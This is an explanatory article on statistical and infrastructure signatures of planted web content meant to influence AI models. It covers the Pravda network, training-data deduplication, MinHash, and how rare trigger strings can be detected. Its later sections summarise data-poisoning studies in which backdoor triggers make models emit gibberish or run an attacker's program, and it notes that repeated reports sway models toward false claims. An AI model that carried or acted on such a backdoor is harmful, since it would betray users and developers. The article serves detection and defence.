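# Statistical and infrastructure signatures of planted web content

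## How web pages reach AI systems, and what it means for content to be planted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire much of their knowledge from text on the open web, and many also look up pages while answering questions. Anyone who can publish a web page may therefore influence a model's later answers. Governments, companies and individuals have reasons to seek this influence, just as they have long tried to influence search results. Planted web content is material that someone publishes to gain such influence while hiding who directs it. Investigators look for measurable traces of it, such as the same text on many sites, or dozens of supposedly separate sites on one server. Innocent pages show these traces too, so it is hard to judge how much any of them proves.

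The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news portals, is among the best-documented examples. It has no connection with the Russian newspapers of the same name. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, first exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. Its report, *Portal Kombat*, counted at least 193 sites and found no original articles on them. The sites copied Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and the web pages of local institutions, using machine translation for Western readers. The oldest dated from 2013 and covered Russian and Ukrainian towns. More followed for Ukrainian cities after the 2022 invasion, and portals in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English opened in June 2023. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide*, a joint investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research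 Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT firm in Russian-occupied Crimea. By early 2025 the network covered more than eighty countries and regions, and DFRLab has since put its output at more than 3.7 million articles.

### From publication to training text

Suppose a small news site publishes an article on 1 June 2026. Before a model can learn from it, a crawler (a program that fetches pages automatically) has to find it. Crawlers follow links and read sitemaps, the lists of addresses that many sites provide for them. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay out in a file called robots.txt, but crawlers can ignore the request. AI companies run their own crawlers and buy pages from other firms, but many also use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that gives away a large new collection of pages about once a month. Each round of collecting is called a crawl,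 and the dated copy it produces is called a snapshot. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that its crawler saved 2.10 billion pages between 2 and 18 June, 479 million of them at addresses it had never visited before. The article may be in that snapshot, in a later one, or in none.

Common Crawl saves the raw code of a page and does not run the scripts in it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of propaganda in the archive, examined pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media under other names. Many Glassbridge sites load their articles through a script, so the archived copies that the researchers opened did not contain the articles.

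If the text is there, a developer's curation pipeline processes it. An extraction program strips out menus and advertisements and leaves plain text. Filters then remove spam, and further steps remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the whole sequence for its web data and is the source of the figures below.

| Step | Documents left (billions) |
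|---|---|
| Text from 104 snapshots, up to December 2024 | 252.6 |
| Filters for spam and adult sites, length, odd symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| Removal of near-duplicates (texts that share most of their word sequences) | 9.8 |
| Removal of passages that recur across documents | 9.7 |
| Selection by topic and quality for the final training mix | 3.15 |

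About one document in eighty reaches the end of the process. A given page has a better chance, because the starting figure includes a page once for every time it was crawled.

Duplicate removal matters most for planted content. If our article ran at fifty addresses, the pipeline would aim to keep one copy. The Olmo team kept whichever near-duplicate had the latest crawl date, so a copy can replace the original. Reflection, an American AI company, instead ranks its sources and keeps the copy from the higher-ranked one. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the loss from near-duplicate removal at 52.6% of the text, excluding non-English pages. Because the training text has lost most of the evidence of copying, an investigator who wants to count copies has to use the snapshots or the live web. Some of the original wording is also gone, because Reflection had models rewrite technical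 passages as tutorials and discussions for a later stage of training.

The filters score whole documents for quality, regardless of who is behind them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens to text that outsiders add to other people's pages. Most of the added text survived extraction, but the filters then removed the great majority of what was left. Even a small remainder can matter, because in earlier work about 250 documents were enough to implant a behaviour in a model.

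It is hard for outsiders to establish whether a model was trained on a particular page. DFRLab tried by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had captured that article at least 17 times. The same method produced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a page captured by a crawler is not necessarily used in training. That is probably right, but the test detects only text that a model has memorised, which is a small part of its training data, and the RT article may have reached Meta through other sites that reprinted it.

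The test could not help with the Pravda network, because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and most of the network's articles were published later. DFRLab could show that the articles are now available as training material. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Some may also have reached a curated dataset. Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners*, published in a personal newsletter, reports about 22,000 contaminated documents in the "high-quality" part of NVIDIA's curated Nemotron dataset.

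### Reading the live page

A chatbot can also use our article without being trained on it. When a user asks about yesterday's news, the system may run a search, open a few pages and write its answer from them. This is called retrieval, and the AI companies use separate programs for it. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index, and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's request calls for it. Anthropic divides these tasks the same way among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. However, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both search and training if a site permits both.

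Training takes months or years to show an effect and removes duplicates along the way. Retrieval can pick up a page soon after publication, and depends on how well the page ranks for the question. VIGINUM found that the network's French site did not appear among the first Google results for broad searches such as "France Ukraine". In October 2023, however, it ranked first for "leader palestine syndicate", a narrow query about current news with few competing pages.

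Retrieval and training also differ in how a developer can remove planted content. A developer can set a retrieval system to ignore a domain. DFRLab's claim that a trained model can only be fixed by retraining it from scratch seems too strong, because in experiments by Graf and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning afterwards removed most of the planted preference from the larger models they tested, though all their models were small by current standards. Retrieved content is still easier to trace, since the answer usually includes a link that an investigator can follow, whereas a claim learned in training leaves no link.

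### What counts as planted

Planted content means pages or passages that someone publishes under coordinated, undisclosed direction so that readers, search engines or AI systems absorb a claim or behaviour. Organic content is everything whose publishers act for their own ordinary reasons, including legitimate copying, and commercial spam if no hidden campaign directs it. Either kind of content can be true or false.

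News coverage of such cases tends to combine three claims that need different evidence: that one operator is behind the pages, that the operator hides this, and that the pages are aimed at machines. Shared servers, accounts or text can point to a common operator. Comparing the sites' public statements with the technical records can reveal concealment. Whether the pages are aimed at machines depends on the operator's intention, and a page's features are poor evidence of that. Four cases show that one of these claims can hold without the others.

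A wire story that runs in fifty newspapers is organic, even though the text is nearly identical everywhere, because each editor chose to print it and the agency's name is usually at the top. Such stories are very common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. An AI assistant drafted labels for 150 of the matching pairs, and two of the authors checked a subset. Wire copy accounted for 52 pairs, sharing between papers with the same owner for 40, and licensed syndication for 22. Most of the rest were errors, where the detector had matched login pages or other boilerplate. Training pipelines report more duplication, but their counts are less informative here. Deleting exact copies reduced the *CuraWeb* (2026) dataset from 184.9 billion documents to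 41.4 billion, but those documents came from twelve years of snapshots, in which one unchanged page can appear many times.

Suppose a marketing company runs forty sites about mattresses and pet food, under forty names, to earn advertising income. It may well be hiding that it runs them all, and it writes the articles more for search engines than for people. The content is still organic, because the company wants clicks and does not care what anyone comes to believe. If it used the same sites to spread the claim that its own mattresses are the safest, so that chatbots would repeat it, the content would be planted. The difference can be hard to see from outside, and the Pravda network may have changed from organic to planted. DFRLab found that TigerWeb's website shared a Google advertising code with fourteen local news sites between 2016 and 2024, and suspects that these sites were the network's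 first version. VIGINUM describes the older portals, which covered sport and festivals, as "relatively apolitical". Someone who found the shared code in 2016 would have correctly inferred a common operator, and could reasonably have concluded that the sites were an advertising business.

In a volunteer campaign, a charity might publish a statement and publicly ask its supporters to post it on their own sites, and several hundred do. The text is identical, but the sites share no owner, server or accounts, and the result is organic because the appeal is public. If the organiser had paid the posters and told them to keep quiet about it, the same pages would be planted, but the only difference would be in a private message that no crawler collects.

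Covert state networks clearly meet the definition of planted content, and the Pravda sites are an example. They present themselves as portals for particular towns and countries, and investigators had to use technical records to work out who ran them. It is less clear whether the sites are aimed at machines. DFRLab calls this almost certain, citing among other things a sitemap and robots.txt file that make the site easy to crawl. Heise's *Poisoning training data* reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, also holds that the network targets both training data and live searches. But VIGINUM, which examined the sites in 2023, described human audiences and search optimisation, and the oldest portals are nearly a decade older than ChatGPT. It is also common for sites to make themselves accessible to crawlers. In its July 2026 snapshot, Common Crawl found 584,107 llms.txt files, in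 which sites describe themselves for language models, and a plugin had produced two thirds of them. Common Crawl also offers site owners a guide to staying visible in the crawls that train AI. The Pravda sites fit the definition whether or not they target machines, since content aimed only at human readers can also be planted.

State media content can be hard to classify as organic or planted. An article in an openly state-run paper is organic in the sense used here, because readers can see who runs the paper. A government script that a seemingly independent paper presents as its own reporting is planted. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the open training corpus CulturaX, or 1.64%, match media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. Text matching alone does not show which of these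 documents were planted.

### Signatures, base rates and likelihood ratios

A signature is a measurable feature that is more common in planted content than in organic content. Its likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is, and equals the feature's probability in planted content divided by its probability in organic content. A feature that appears on 90% of planted pages and 30% of organic ones has a ratio of 3.

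With a ratio of 3, the probability that a page with the feature is planted still depends on the base rate, meaning the share of pages in the population that are planted. Suppose 100 pages in a collection of 10,000 are planted. The feature will appear on 90 of those and on 2,970 of the 9,900 organic pages, so a page that has it is planted with a probability of 90 in 3,060, or about 3%. In terms of odds, multiplying 1 to 99 by three gives 3 to 99. Among sites already under suspicion, where perhaps half are planted, the same feature raises even odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The feature's absence is evidence that a page is organic, because 70% of organic pages lack it but only 10% of planted ones do, a ratio of seven to one.

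The percentage for organic pages is easier to obtain than the one for planted pages, because a researcher can sample ordinary pages and count. Known planted pages come from networks that were caught, often because of the feature being measured, so the feature tends to look more typical of planting than it is. Sometimes the organic percentage alone can set an upper limit on the ratio. If 18.9% of ordinary news articles have a near-copy at another outlet, the ratio for near-copies among news articles cannot exceed about 5.3, even if every planted article has one. The true limit is probably lower, because Metales and colleagues sampled only about 28% of their corpus and so missed many matching copies.

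## Near-duplicate text across many sites

A copied article is rarely identical to its original. A newspaper that reprints an agency story may cut the last paragraphs and write its own headline, and the operator of a covert network may change the town's name on each site. A character-by-character comparison would miss both copies, so investigators and builders of training sets measure how much text two pages share. Most use a method that Andrei Broder set out at Digital Equipment Corporation in the 1990s and tested on 30 million pages from the AltaVista search engine.

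### Measuring shared text

The method starts by cutting each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles. With five-word shingles, the first covers words one to five, the second covers words two to six, and so on. Take two sentences that might appear on two local news sites:

- The council in Dayton will raise water prices in June.
- The council in Toledo will raise water prices in June.

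Each sentence has ten words, which make six five-word shingles. The first four differ because they contain the town's name. The last two, "will raise water prices in" and "raise water prices in June", are the same in both sentences.

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of shingles that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one. In symbols, J(A,B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. Here the texts share two of ten distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.2.

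That is a low score for two sentences that differ by one word. Changing a word alters every shingle that contains it, up to five, and a short sentence has few others. The effect is much smaller in a full article. A 400-word article has 396 shingles, and if two versions differ in a single town name, they still share 391 of the 401 shingles that appear in either, a similarity of 0.98. Even if the name occurs ten times, well spaced, the similarity is about 0.78, so swapping place names does not hide a copied article.

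*Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data-mining textbook, recommends making shingles long enough that any given shingle is unlikely to appear in any given document. Single-word shingles would make most English articles look alike, but if shingles were very long, a few small edits would make a copy look like a new text.

Jaccard similarity works poorly for a short passage inside a long page. A planted 100-word paragraph and the 1,000-word article that contains it have a similarity of only about 0.1. Broder's *On the resemblance and containment of documents* defines a second measure for this case, containment, which is the share of one text's shingles that also occur in the other. The planted paragraph's containment in the article is 1.

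### Comparing millions of pages

Comparing every page with every other takes too long. In *CS246*, a Stanford course on large datasets, Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. At a million comparisons a second, checking them all would take five days, and ten million documents would take more than a year. Two techniques make the task manageable.

The first, MinHash, replaces each document's shingles with a short list of numbers, which Broder called a sketch. A hash function turns every shingle into a number that is effectively random but always the same for the same shingle. The program keeps only the smallest number from each document. The two sentences in the council example contain ten different shingles between them, and each shingle is equally likely to have the smallest number. If one of the two shared shingles has it, both sentences keep the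 same number. Otherwise, they keep different numbers. The probability of a match is therefore 2 in 10, which is the Jaccard similarity.

One match or mismatch is weak evidence of similarity, so the program repeats the step with many hash functions. With 64 of them, the two sentences should match on about 13 numbers, and the fraction that match estimates the similarity. The standard error is √(J(1−J)/64), which is 0.05 here and never more than about 0.06.

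The second technique, locality-sensitive hashing, picks out the pairs that are worth comparing. Suppose the program divides each sketch of 64 numbers into 16 bands of four. It puts two documents in the same bucket if all four numbers in a band agree, and any two documents that share at least one bucket become a candidate pair. For documents with similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s⁴ and disagrees with probability 1−s⁴. All 16 bands disagree with probability (1−s⁴)¹⁶. With b bands of r numbers, the probability that a pair becomes a candidate is therefore

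1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

The table gives an illustrative calculation for b = 16 and r = 4. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a training corpus of Somali web pages, documents the same setting.

| Similarity of the two texts | Probability that the program compares them |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 0.81 | 0.9999 |

Close copies almost always become candidates, and most unrelated pages never do. More numbers per band would produce fewer false candidates but miss more real copies. The program then checks the candidates and discards those below a similarity threshold. SomaliWeb uses 0.80, which is suitable for deleting only obvious repeats. An investigator should probably use a lower threshold, since two long articles with a similarity of 0.6 are hard to explain without copying. Metales and colleagues, whose count of copied news articles supplied the base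 rate in the previous section, used 0.6. Their result depends little on that choice, since the share of articles with a near-copy is 19.9% at a threshold of 0.5 and 17.4% at 0.7.

Finally, the program joins matching pairs into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, all three join the same cluster, even if A and B are not very similar. This causes few problems in news. In the clusters of three or more articles that Metales and colleagues found, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest article in their cluster. But a cluster does not show who copied whom. For example, two newspapers may each summarise the same press release, and a third may copy one of them.

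### How often innocent pages match

Duplication was already common on the early web. In Broder's test on 30 million pages from 1996, 12.3 million belonged to a cluster at a similarity threshold of 50%. *SomaliWeb v1* reports a recent figure for a small language, with about 18% of its documents in a cluster at a stricter threshold of 80%. Neither count separates copies on one site from copies across sites, so they don't give a base rate for near-duplicate text across many sites.

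The news study does make this separation, because it counted only matches between different outlets. Its 18.9% figure comes from comparing five-word shingles from the first 2,000 characters of each article across 6,877 outlets. The labels on 150 matching pairs show why the text matched. For three of the kinds below, Metales and colleagues also name the evidence that would confirm each explanation: an agency credit, an ownership register and a common source document.

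| Reason for the match | Pairs | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Wire copy from a news agency | 52 | Agency credit or dateline |
| Same owner | 40 | Ownership register |
| Licensed syndication | 22 | Credit line, or the original publisher |
| Press release | 8 | The release itself |
| Aggregator | 1 | Link to the original |
| Detector error | 27 | Reading both pages |

All 27 errors came from boilerplate. When the researchers deleted every line that occurs in at least 20 articles and reran the comparison, the share of matches that were real copies rose from 82% to 97%, but the detector missed seven real copies it had found before. Broder, Glassman and colleagues faced the same problem in the 1990s. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, they ignored any shingle that appeared in more than 1,000 documents, because nearly all such shingles were machine-generated and some made unrelated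 pages look alike.

This cleaning step can delete the planted text that an investigator is looking for. A paragraph that an operator places on 300 sites occurs in more than 20 articles, so the rule would delete it along with the boilerplate. Investigators who use the rule should list the deleted lines and read the most frequent ones.

Large clusters are rare. Of the 12,243 clusters in the news sample, 7,550 covered only two outlets and 165 covered more than ten. A large cluster is still not strong evidence of planting, because popular agency stories produce them too. The sample also missed many matching copies, so a text it found at fifty outlets may have appeared at well over a hundred.

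Investigators can recognise copying more easily than they can explain it. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 pairs of articles, some matching and some not. They agreed every time on whether one article depended on another or on a common source, but they chose the same exact label in only 84 cases. Their most common disagreement was between agency copy and sharing within a media group.

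### Copying that syndication does not explain

An ordinary reprint usually shows some sign of why it exists, such as an agency credit or a declared owner shared by both papers. Planted copies are more likely to lack a credit, a licence and a declared owner, to appear under a false local identity, and to run under names with no visible connection to each other. Some of these signs are much stronger evidence of planting than others.

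A missing credit is weak evidence that text was planted, because newspapers also remove credits when they edit agency copy. Metales and colleagues tested their detector on articles edited in this way, with the dateline, credit, first line and last 30% removed. The detector linked 92% of these copies to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had reworded. Newspapers also rely on outside text more than their bylines suggest. A 2008 study by Lewis and colleagues, which the same paper cites, found that most articles in British national newspapers relied wholly or mainly on agency copy or public-relations material.

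A false credit is a much stronger sign, because routine editing does not produce one. One clear example is the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as an "expert community" based in Israel and whose website was registered in February 2025. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, and told the model to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the website linked to named experts and traced 34 to other places online. Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, wrote one of these, on the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, and Cambridge University Press published it, but the website credited a professor at Nottingham. Another came from the Migration Policy Institute, a research organisation, but the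 website named an Australian professor of food science as the author.

The institute's message was in a "sovereignty index" and a series of country reports, which favored Russia and were harsh about Western governments, rather than in the copied articles. OpenAI thinks the operators included real scholarship to make the site look legitimate. A search for one text on many sites could easily have missed the copying, because an article that appears only at its original address and on the institute's site forms a cluster of two, the most common size for innocent duplicates. The share of a site's articles that come from unrelated publishers is a more useful measure. It was 94% here, although the sample covered only articles linked to experts. An honest news aggregator could have the same share, but it would have no reason to invent authors.

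The copying also does not identify the operator. OpenAI linked the operator to Russia mainly through the accounts it banned. The website's original material contained a smaller clue, a reference to the "Svetofor coalition" in a report on Germany. Germans call that alliance of parties the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

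An outsider can't easily establish that a site lacks a licence, because licences are private contracts. Unless the original publisher confirms that it gave no permission, an investigator knows only that the page does not mention any. Ownership is easier to check and often provides the innocent explanation. The investigator then has to check whether readers could have known about the owner.

This question arises with Metric Media, an American company. Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025), in *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, came across its sites while studying how stories travel. They collected 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites between January 2022 and July 2023 and grouped passages by meaning, using a language model instead of MinHash. They then used one algorithm to estimate from publication dates which sites took stories from which others,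 and another to divide the resulting network into communities.

One community contained 338 sites with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. They looked like local newspapers but largely repeated the same text, including an article on herd immunity to COVID-19. Metric Media owned and operated all of them, and registration records supported the connection. The sites were unusual because they were named after places far apart but had so little text of their own. Belonging to a community was not suspicious in itself, since the same procedure put 885 mainstream and tabloid sites in one group and 492 locally oriented news sites in another.

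The Metric Media sites are clearly coordinated, but it is less certain that their content counts as planted. Local papers in an ordinary chain also print the same national stories, and nobody calls that covert if the chain's name is on the page. Hanley and colleagues describe the material as algorithmically generated and right-wing, but they estimated that the average site leaned only slightly to the right, and the sites rarely wrote about Republicans or Democrats. Whether the content counts as planted depends on what each site told its readers about its owner and purpose, which can't be determined by comparing texts.

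Publishing under separate outlet names may also help an operator persuade a language model. Metales and colleagues asked language models to judge false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, accepted 6% of the claims when given one report, 71% when given three identical reports from three outlets, and none when all three came from the same outlet. For phi4, a somewhat larger model from Microsoft, the figures were 21%, 90% and 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models tested, was less affected. Its acceptance rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance, and fell to zero when the reports came with a note that they were reprints of one story. All of these models are now old, but an operator would have a reason to run the same text under many names if a system counts outlets.

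Of the 123 labelled pairs that were real copies, 114 came from agencies, common owners or licensed syndication. If an investigator could rule out all three innocent explanations, about 7% of the copies would remain. If the labelled pairs are typical, about 1.3% of news articles have a near-copy that none of the three explains, so ruling them out would raise the upper limit on the likelihood ratio from about 5 to about 75. This rough estimate rests on only nine pairs and assumes that the investigator can recognise every licence and every owner. In practice, some innocent copies will remain unexplained, and the ratio will be lower.

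### Tracing one text through the news archive

An investigator who has one suspicious article can search for its exact wording elsewhere. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) presents a search of this kind for CC-News, Common Crawl's separate news archive. It covers 1.357 billion articles from August 2016 to April 2026.

The search uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the archive's text, sorted alphabetically by the characters that follow. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list where they could be, and the distance between the two gives the number of occurrences. A typical search of the whole archive takes less than a hundredth of a second, and the phrase can be any length and in any language.

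The Metric Media article on herd immunity contains the words "More than 50 percent of US citizens are considered fully vaccinated against COVID-19". An investigator could search for this exact phrase and sort the matches by date, keeping the address of each. If the earliest matches are from a news agency, the text was probably syndicated. If they all appear within a day or so on sites with no common owner or credit, the case deserves a closer look. Because some outlets cut the beginning or end of an article, the investigator should repeat the search with a sentence from another part of it. The search will miss any copy that changes even one word of the phrase.

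Lazzaroni and colleagues write that identical text can reveal, among other things, coordinated influence operations and legitimate syndication. The search finds the copies quickly, but the investigator still has to find out why they exist. It can also identify sites that publish almost nothing except other people's text.

Some gaps in the archive could mislead an investigator about where a text came from. Common Crawl finds these articles through news feeds and sitemaps, so a site that offers neither may be absent. Paywalled articles are missing too. The number of articles falls from about the middle of 2023, when many publishers began to block Common Crawl's crawler. If a covert site copies reporting from a newspaper that blocks the crawler, the archive may contain only the copy, which would make the covert site look like the source. The archive does cover many obscure sites, as two thirds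 of its 103,052 domains rank outside the million most popular. The crawler usually saves a page in the month it was published, so the save dates are accurate enough to follow a story over a season but not to establish who published first on a given day.

### What deduplication removes

Lazzaroni and colleagues kept every duplicate so that researchers could study copying. Duplicates have been removed from most training datasets, so the same search there would make a widely reprinted article look as if it had appeared only once.

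The surviving copy may also point to the wrong publisher. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) kept one randomly chosen document from each cluster, so an original with 49 copies had one chance in fifty of surviving. For its open language model, *K2-V2* (2025) preferred documents from curated collections to those from Common Crawl, and newer documents to older ones, which often removes the original. *Olmo 3* kept one arbitrary copy of each identical document per snapshot before looking for near-duplicates, so the final cluster sizes, even if recorded, would have understated the number of sites.

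Some dataset builders now preserve part of the evidence. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual successor to FineWeb, keeps one document per cluster but records how many the cluster originally had. This count shows that copies existed but not where they were. It also doesn't show that many sites had them, because it includes repeat captures of one page in different snapshots. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), on a collection of European Portuguese pages, describes software that is more useful to an investigator because it can keep all the duplicates and label each with its cluster's number and size.

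Both teams recorded cluster sizes for a different purpose, to weight documents in training, and this could help an operator who copies text widely. The FineWeb2 team found that documents from some cluster sizes passed its quality filters more often than others, and experimented with repeating the best group up to ten times in training. The Portuguese pipeline gives more weight to documents from larger clusters, but limits the weight of very large ones because they tend to be spam or boilerplate. A planted article on a moderate number of sites could therefore count for more in training than the same article on one site, even after deduplication leaves only one copy.

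Investigators also remove duplicates, if only to avoid rereading the same article. They lose nothing if they first save the address, date and cluster number of every copy.

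## Rare strings that look like triggers

In a backdoor attack, someone places the same short string of characters, called a trigger, in many documents and follows it each time with the kind of output they want a model to produce. A model trained on enough of these documents learns the connection but behaves normally until a user, or a web page it reads, supplies the trigger. The documents may have nothing else in common, so a search for near-duplicates can miss them.

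Triggers tend to be rare because the ordinary uses of a common phrase would swamp the planted ones. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 documents in which gibberish follows the word "however", and the word also occurs in 100 million ordinary documents. For every document that teaches the model to write gibberish after "however", 400,000 teach it to carry on normally. If the attacker instead uses a string that occurs nowhere else, gibberish follows it every time it appears in the training data. A rare trigger also keeps the backdoor hidden, since the developer's testers would notice a model that broke down at "however". In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) made their secret prompts out of random tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to avoid interference from the rest of the training data.

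### How many documents a trigger needs

The figure of 250 documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training text, which for a large model would mean an unrealistic number of pages. To test this, the researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed at random into the training text. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, and some of the smaller ones received half or double the usual amount. The researchers ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

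The researchers trained models to write gibberish in response to a trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its output, which is low for predictable, fluent text and high for random words.

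With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200, and readers can already notice a rise of 50. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work reliably in any model. The researchers also resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this second backdoor.

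*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this, and their backdoors triggered a less harmful behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models that operate a computer, and the trigger was supposed to make the model run a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, a rare trigger worked on their largest model (4 billion parameters) at least once in 32 attempts for 10.5% of test prompts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4% in a single run, compared with zero on the same tasks without the trigger.

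The 250-document result therefore holds for a simple behaviour in a model without post-training, and more harmful behaviours probably need more documents. It is unclear how many documents an attack on a current frontier model would need. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models, but they tested only small ones.

### Measuring a suspicious string

Suppose an investigator notices an odd string on a web page and can search a snapshot of a billion documents for it. The investigator can check how many documents and domains contain the string, whether the same kind of text follows it, and whether it has any use outside those documents.

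A phrase search like the one described for the news archive gives the number of matching documents, but the number of domains they appear on is often more informative. If all 250 documents are on one site, the cause is probably a harmless error, such as a faulty page template. An innocent cause is harder to think of if they are spread across 200 sites with no common owner or software.

As with copied articles, it is better to count these strings in the raw snapshot than in finished training text. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, only about 4% of the comments added to web pages survived both text extraction and filtering. At that rate, 250 poisoned comments in the training text would mean about 6,300 in the snapshot. The difference would probably be larger for gibberish, because it would survive less often than the readable questions and answers in the simulation. Some developers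 also have models rewrite their training text, which removes most such strings.

To measure what follows the string, the investigator compares it with the snapshot as a whole. Say the string occurs in 250 of the billion documents, and 240 of those contain gibberish. In the whole snapshot, 1 document in 10,000 contains gibberish, so if the string had nothing to do with gibberish, about 0.025 of the 250 documents would contain it. The ratio of observed to expected is

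240 / 0.025 = 9,600.

Analysts often give the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is about 13 bits here. Each additional bit means that the ratio has doubled.

Chance cannot explain 240 documents where 0.025 are expected, but a high ratio of observed to expected documents means little without a high count. A string that occurs only once, in a document that contains gibberish, has a ratio of 10,000, compared with 9,600 in the example. The snapshot's 100,000 documents with gibberish are full of strings that occur nowhere else, and these would fill the top of a list ranked by this ratio alone.

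The investigator also has to decide what counts as "the same kind of text". Gibberish is easy to define in advance, and a program can recognise it. If the documents contain product reviews or computer commands, the investigator may be tempted to read them first and then choose a category that fits. One safeguard is to choose the category using half of the documents and then count how many in the other half fit it.

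### Innocent strings with fixed surroundings

The ratio of 9,600 shows that the string and the gibberish occur together. It is not a likelihood ratio for planting, which would compare how often planted and organic strings have such predictable surrounding text. Many organic strings do, including the copyright headers of source-code files. In a sample output that Anthropic published from the 250-document study, a 13-billion-parameter model continued one of these headers, without the trigger, with the usual licence terms. It had presumably learned this association from ordinary files, in the same way that it learned to write gibberish after the trigger.

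| String | What usually follows it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Licence notice in source code | The same legal terms | The published licence |
| Template or advertising code | The same script | The software's documentation |
| Product identifier | Specifications and prices | The manufacturer's catalogue |
| Marker in the files of an AI test | Test questions | The test's documentation |
| Symbols left by a failed file conversion | Garbled text | Other files from the same software |

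Failed conversions are the most likely source of confusion in the gibberish example because they produce odd characters and garbled text together on unrelated sites. Template code is the most common kind of string that looks like a trigger. Graf and colleagues found that 292,501 of 330,567 archived pages with advertising slots contained empty placeholders, which are standard code that loads an advertisement when someone opens the page. Text extraction removes most of this code, so the code is mainly a problem in raw snapshots.

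An example with invented numbers shows how innocent strings can outnumber triggers. Suppose that a snapshot contains a million innocent rare strings that each occur in at least 50 documents, and that 1% of them have surroundings as fixed as those of a trigger. The snapshot also contains ten real triggers, all with fixed surroundings. The likelihood ratio is then 100, but the investigator has a list of 10,010 strings, and only about one in a thousand is a trigger. If the investigator looks up the strings and finds another use for 99% of the innocent ones, 110 strings remain, and about one in eleven is a trigger. Looking up the strings therefore narrows the list about as much as checking their surroundings does. The real percentages are unknown. Researchers made all the triggers described in this section for their own experiments, so it is also unclear what a trigger in a real campaign would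 look like.

*CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a similar problem inside a model that sorts text into positive and negative. The model was poisoned so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" would make it answer "positive". When three-word combinations were ranked by how strongly the model connected them with that answer, the real trigger came 1,892nd. Combinations with words such as "beautifully" and "wunderbar" ranked near the top because those words really are positive.

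Website owners also plant unique text, which security researchers call a canary token, to find out who copies their pages. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and companies. Each page had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food. The server filled the blanks differently for every crawler and showed a returning crawler the same details. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies. If a chatbot gave details that only one crawler had received, its information had come through that crawler.

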